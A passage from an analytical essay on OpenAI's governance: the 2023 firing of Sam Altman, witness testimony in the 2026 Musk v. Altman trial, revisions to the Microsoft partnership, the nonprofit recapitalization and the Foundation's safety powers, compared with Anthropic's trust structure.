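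Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive piece of evidence in either set. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Altman allegedly offered the same job to two people, told contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream, and misrepresented safety requirements. Any one of these might seem minor, so the case depends on how many there were. That helps explain why the board's one-sentence statement persuaded so few people. It also makes the case hard for outsiders to check, because the documents are not public and Amodei runs a competitor.

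A month later, four of the people involved testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*. Toner said the firing had "no one single cause" but followed a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. She said the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). McCauley described "repeated crisis events" and a culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. In testimony covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026), she said that the board's structure could resist pressure from investors, but that it needed OpenAI's leaders to keep the directors informed.

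Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year and had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). This weakens the impression that the directors acted on a whim, but it also makes their silence harder to excuse. They had a file of evidence, yet staff complained in their letter that the directors had never produced anything in writing.

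Mira Murati's evidence carries particular weight because she wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her testimony that he would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he was at times deceptive. She still pressed the directors for a fuller justification for firing him, because she feared OpenAI would fall apart. Her example shows that someone can believe Altman misled people and still think firing him was a mistake.

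Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, supported Toner on one point, testifying that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication to the directors. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was hardly neutral. The other witnesses' accounts were not fully independent of one another, since the directors had relied partly on what Sutskever and other executives told them. But Murati and the three directors who testified described Altman's behaviour in much the same way, even though they had not all wanted the same outcome in 2023.

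Altman denied it. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he testified, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, and he blamed the conflict on misunderstandings. When Musk's lawyer listed the four witnesses, Altman replied that he was not aware of their testimony but disagreed with it. He acknowledged only miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

### Dishonesty and safety as separate grounds

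Most of the evidence suggests that the board did not fire Altman over a belief that his AI was becoming dangerous. Emmett Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, wrote that they had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Brad Lightcap told staff much the same, and WilmerHale later agreed. Many people assumed otherwise in 2023, and Sutskever encouraged this by telling staff that the directors were doing their duty to make sure OpenAI built AGI that benefits all of humanity.

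Disagreeing about how much risk to take is different, though, from giving people false information about it. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed releases for safety. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). The New Yorker also reported that Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India before completing a required safety review. McCauley heard about it from an employee as she left the meeting.

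David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained to the jury why such incidents matter to directors. Musk's lawyers asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said a board could not accept that, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was testifying for Musk at $1,500 an hour, but his reasoning is sound regardless. Directors who must judge whether a product is safe enough need to know whether anyone has checked it. If the chief executive misleads them about that, they have grounds to remove him without showing that the product was dangerous.

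So the best case for the firing is about Altman's honesty with the board, which mattered for safety because the directors could not oversee it without reliable information. No evidence has emerged that they stopped a dangerous system or that one was about to appear.

### What the jury left undecided

The trial did not settle who was telling the truth. Musk wanted Altman and Brockman removed and about $150 billion in damages paid to OpenAI's charity. The jury was to decide whether the defendants were liable, and the judge would decide any remedy, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026). On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected the suit because Musk had sued after the legal deadline for his claims, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

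That verdict clears OpenAI of liability to Musk. It does not mean that the jurors believed Altman over his former colleagues or thought OpenAI had kept to its mission. Musk's lawyers brought up the firing to argue that Altman was untrustworthy, but the firing itself was not on trial, so a verdict for Musk would not have established that the board was right to dismiss him.

### The same doubt, with opposite remedies

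Toner and McCauley also wrote in their Economist article that they had joined the board hoping OpenAI could govern itself, and left believing that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Thompson could have agreed, though his remedy was an ordinary for-profit company. Toner and McCauley concluded that governments must regulate AI companies, which Thompson had opposed. If profit pushes companies to risk other people's safety, removing the nonprofit board leaves that pressure in place. Regulation could counter it, but only if regulators can find out what happens inside an AI lab, which OpenAI's own directors had struggled to do.

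IAI's *We need to democratize AI* objects to the board on other grounds. The article argues that it was alarming for so much to depend on four people who answered to nobody and had explained themselves only vaguely. It proposes a form of corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity's interests than a self-appointed board has. This objection is harder for the board's defenders to answer than Thompson's, because directors who claim to act for all of humanity should be able to say who gave them that role.

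Even Altman accepted part of the diagnosis. In a podcast interview reported by California Insider, he said that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Kachwala, 2024) reports that Taylor and Summers agreed with Toner and McCauley that AI needs effective regulation. In the same week, OpenAI announced a new safety and security committee led by members of its own board.

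## What became of Microsoft's gain and of nonprofit control, 2023 to 2026

Thompson claimed that Microsoft had gained from the crisis and that OpenAI's structure did not suit its mission. Microsoft did gain a great deal, though not in the way he described. OpenAI's leaders came to agree with much of his view of the structure and tried to end the nonprofit's control, but two state attorneys general stood in their way.

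### A gain that depended on OpenAI's survival

The transfer of staff to Microsoft that Thompson likened to an acquisition never happened, because Altman returned to OpenAI within days. According to Courthouse News, Nadella testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that he had worried employees would leave en masse, and that he tried to hire Altman and Brockman because "we wanted to hang on to the band." He called the firing "amateur city" and complained that no director had warned him or later given him a clear reason.

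Musk's lawyer also asked Nadella about an interview in which he had said that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". Nadella answered that he had been talking about technology. He said that Microsoft would have kept its position in the AI under development if OpenAI had collapsed: "It all just doesn't disappear." That supports Thompson's reading of the licence, but Nadella's hurry to hire the developers suggests that he did not think the licence was enough. The jury also saw texts in which he and Altman discussed candidates for the new board, so Microsoft had some informal influence over the board even though it had no vote there.

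By January 2025 Thompson had stopped treating OpenAI and Microsoft as a unit. In Stratechery's *Stargate* he argued that OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project and a revised Microsoft deal had ended the important part of the partnership. Two months later he asked Altman whether trouble had been inevitable once both companies sold products directly to users. Altman replied that nobody had expected OpenAI to become a giant consumer company.

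The companies rewrote their contract in October 2025, when OpenAI changed its corporate form, and again on 27 April 2026. The main terms changed as follows:

| | November 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence | Excluded AGI | Ran to 2032 and included AGI | Runs to 2032, but is no longer exclusive |
| Who decides that OpenAI has built AGI | The nonprofit board | OpenAI, if an independent expert panel agrees | No effect on the contract |
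| Where OpenAI may sell | Its models through Azure or directly | Models for developers on Azure only, other products on any cloud | Everything on any cloud, but first on Azure |
| Payments to Microsoft | A share of returns, subject to the profit cap | A share of revenue until the panel confirms AGI | A share of revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total |

The 2025 terms cast doubt on two things Thompson believed in 2023. He had called Microsoft's licence perpetual, but OpenAI presented a licence through 2032 as an extension. He also thought Microsoft was already free to pursue AGI on its own using OpenAI's technology, but the announcement listed the right to pursue AGI independently as new, and limited Microsoft's computing power if it used OpenAI's technology. Later contracts may have changed the terms he described, or he may have overestimated Microsoft's rights in 2023.

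In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In February 2026 OpenAI made Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, and Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action.

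The April agreement removed the source of that dispute. Microsoft announced that it would stop sharing its revenue with OpenAI, while OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Particle News puts those payments at 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, up to a total of $38 billion. This change ended what remained of the AGI clause. After October 2025 a finding of AGI could no longer take OpenAI's models away from Microsoft, but until April it could still have stopped the payments and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods.

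Thompson thought the agreement made sense for both sides. He wrote in Stratechery the next day that Azure's exclusivity was "actively damaging Microsoft's investment in OpenAI", because many businesses wanted AI models on the cloud they already used, where Anthropic could serve them but OpenAI could not. He argued that being a major shareholder in OpenAI now mattered more to Microsoft than having something its cloud rivals lacked. OpenAI would forgo revenue from Azure to reach AWS's customers. In 2023 he had given nearly the opposite advice, telling customers who wanted OpenAI's models to get them through Azure.

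### How much Microsoft owns and earns

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement put Microsoft's stake at about 27 per cent, then worth roughly $135 billion, once everyone's holdings were counted. It also gave a figure of 32.5 per cent, which left out the effect of recent funding rounds in which OpenAI had issued shares to other investors. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* (2025), Mowshowitz took 32.5 per cent as the stake before the nonprofit received its shares. He calculated that Microsoft should therefore have ended up with 24 per cent, and he suspected that it had obtained extra shares. But OpenAI attributed the difference between its two figures to the funding rounds, so those figures alone don't support his suspicion.

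Microsoft still held about 27 per cent of OpenAI on 31 March 2026, according to a bubbles.town summary of its quarterly filing. By then it had paid $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. Particle News estimates the stake at $228 billion, based on the $852 billion valuation at which OpenAI raised money in February. On paper, that would be about nineteen times what Microsoft had paid. OpenAI raised $122 billion in that round, about a seventh of the valuation, so Microsoft's percentage will fall if OpenAI had not issued all the new shares by 31 March.

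Microsoft also earns money from OpenAI as a customer. Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, reports from the annual filing that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026. In the following quarter it was $10 billion, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, notes that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licences and Surface devices. Microsoft does not disclose how much of this revenue is profit. At the end of June, OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion.

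Thompson was right that Microsoft would come out ahead, but he expected it to do so by hiring OpenAI's staff and leaving the company behind. Instead, Microsoft gained by owning part of an independent OpenAI that could raise money from others and sell through Microsoft's rivals. He was also right about the danger of relying on OpenAI. Although OpenAI's board now has obligations to investors, Microsoft still depends heavily on a company it does not control. About 70 per cent of Microsoft's AI revenue depended on OpenAI in August 2026, according to an analysis reported by Corden (2026) in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*.

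### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder that gave grants for health care, education and science. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and campaigned against the plan, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (2025) that the nonprofit would have lost all control over the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, he said, would also have lost most of their authority over it, because that authority comes from their power to supervise charities.

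While this plan was pending, Thompson interviewed Altman for Stratechery. In *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), he asked whether the nonprofit was now "kind of like a millstone around the company's neck", and whether Altman would do it differently if he could start again. Altman said that of course he would have, had he known what he knew by then. He said the founders had expected to run a research laboratory and had no plan for a product or revenue.

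Altman's answer supports Thompson's view that the structure was a mistake, but Altman had briefly lost his job because of that structure and was trying to replace it when he answered. He also did not mention the founders' objection to letting a single for-profit company control superintelligence. That objection applied whether or not OpenAI had anything to sell, and ChatGPT's success arguably made it more pressing.

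OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. Whitmer, who was one of the campaigners, gives them some of the credit because he thinks they encouraged the attorneys general to stand up to a wealthy opponent. But the attorneys general clearly had leverage of their own, because OpenAI wanted their assurance, before it went ahead, that they would not object.

### What the Foundation controls now

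OpenAI completed the recapitalization in October 2025, and its agreement with California is dated 27 October. The capped-profit company became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received 26 per cent of the company.

The Foundation's control comes from a special kind of stock, the Class N share, rather than from that 26 per cent. This stock gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could therefore sell its whole financial stake and still choose the board. The Foundation can also dismiss directors, but Whitmer points out that two-thirds of the other investors can do so as well. Investors had no such vote in 2023. The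 company also needs the Foundation's written consent to change its mission or sell its main assets.

The strongest protections concern safety. When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation and can order the company to halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee need not give formal reasons and must not consider competition or market timing. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings.

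The attorneys general can enforce these terms, whereas the board could not count on such enforcement in 2023. California is entitled to regular meetings and to 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission, and Whitmer says that either state could sue if OpenAI broke its commitments. Shareholders with at least 2 per cent might also be able to sue if the company put profit ahead of safety. By July 2026 California's attorney general had confirmed, in reply to a records request, that he was investigating OpenAI.

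Whitmer considers the result far better than the December 2024 plan but "a bad deal compared to what OpenAI should have been". The old nonprofit could direct everything the company did, while the Foundation's special authority is largely limited to safety and security. Aguilar and Bracy note that the company's articles do not define either term. OpenAI could therefore treat decisions about prices, partnerships or how to allocate computing power as ordinary business, in which directors may weigh investors' interests.

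Whitmer sees the greatest loss in the control of AGI. Under the 2019 arrangement, the nonprofit alone was to govern AGI for everyone's benefit. Now OpenAI can sell it like any other product, and Microsoft can use it until 2032. Thompson complained in 2023 that a charity had handed its work to Microsoft. For AGI, that handover went further in 2025, and this time the nonprofit's own board agreed to it.

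### What the nonprofit gave up in money

Mowshowitz calls the recapitalization a theft because it removed the caps on investors' returns. He cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps would have let investors receive about $272 billion in all, with any further profits going to the nonprofit. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $728 billion under the caps, whereas a 26 per cent stake would bring it $260 billion. Mowshowitz puts the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and perhaps above $500 billion.

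This calculation depends heavily on what would have happened otherwise. The Economist reported that the caps were to rise by 20 per cent a year. At that rate they would have doubled in about four years, so large profits that arrived slowly might have gone mostly to investors anyway. New investors might also have refused to accept a cap. Mowshowitz answers that OpenAI could have offered them uncapped shares without lifting the cap for investors who had already accepted it. His objection is strong because Microsoft and the other early backers had agreed in writing to limited returns.

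In exchange, the Foundation gained interests in OpenAI worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on the same holdings. The rights pay out only if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, although it has promised $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI.

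### Whether the Foundation would use its powers

Ellen Aprill, one of the legal scholars who defended the directors' mandate, also thinks the settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals did. But she worries about directors who serve on both boards, and told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." When Bret Taylor testified in May 2026, the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The attorneys general required the Foundation to have, within a year, a second director who would serve only on its own board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI. He attends the company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

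Mowshowitz was fairly content with the new control rights as written but doubted that the Foundation would use them, because he considered its board captured by Altman. He also wanted the Foundation to be able to appoint and dismiss the chief executive directly. It can now do this only through the company's board, whose members it can replace. Because the two boards currently overlap, mostly the same people would make both decisions, so the extra step matters less than their willingness to confront Altman.

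Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control illusory because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The board's attempt to remove Altman is a counterexample, but it failed, and the new structure does little to address the reason, since employees still hold shares and can still leave. A committee that blocked a lucrative release might face the same threat of resignations as the directors did in 2023, although it could now point to a legal duty that the attorneys general can enforce.

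Whitmer worries about the committee's resources as well as its courage. In November 2025 it had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff. One member was Adam D'Angelo, the only director who voted to fire Altman and kept his seat.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group assesses a model's risks, but Altman or someone he designates decides whether to release it. The committee can overrule a decision to release. It is unclear whether the committee played any part here, and Jain's explanation would fit an ordinary management decision. OpenAI was evidently willing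 to delay a product over safety, but the delay is weak evidence that the Foundation could force it to.

### The companies Thompson expected to weaken

Thompson thought the crisis had made OpenAI less likely to join the largest technology companies. OpenAI kept its staff, and by July 2026 it had filed its first papers for a share offering that could value it at up to $1 trillion. Aguilar and Bracy say OpenAI's nonprofit would be the first American charity to take a company it controls public. They want regulators to make OpenAI tell investors that the charity must put its mission ahead of the share price. OpenAI's investors have received similar warnings since 2019 and have kept investing.

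Thompson was more wrong about Anthropic, whose independence he had called "increasingly tenuous". By April 2026 he was describing its presence on several clouds as a real advantage over OpenAI. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record, and the Associated Press reported that it was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading.

Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so its success fits Thompson's preference for that form. But it combines self-interest with the kind of rules he distrusted. It is a public benefit corporation with a Long-Term Benefit Trust designed for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. Stokel-Walker reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders keep 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, so outside investors cannot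 outvote them, but those votes let them choose only the other three directors.

Anthropic is a useful comparison because it combined a mission-minded board with several suppliers of computing power and avoided OpenAI's dependence on a single backer. But its trust has not faced a public confrontation like the one at OpenAI. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and notes that the founders helped select the first trustees. He has also seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.
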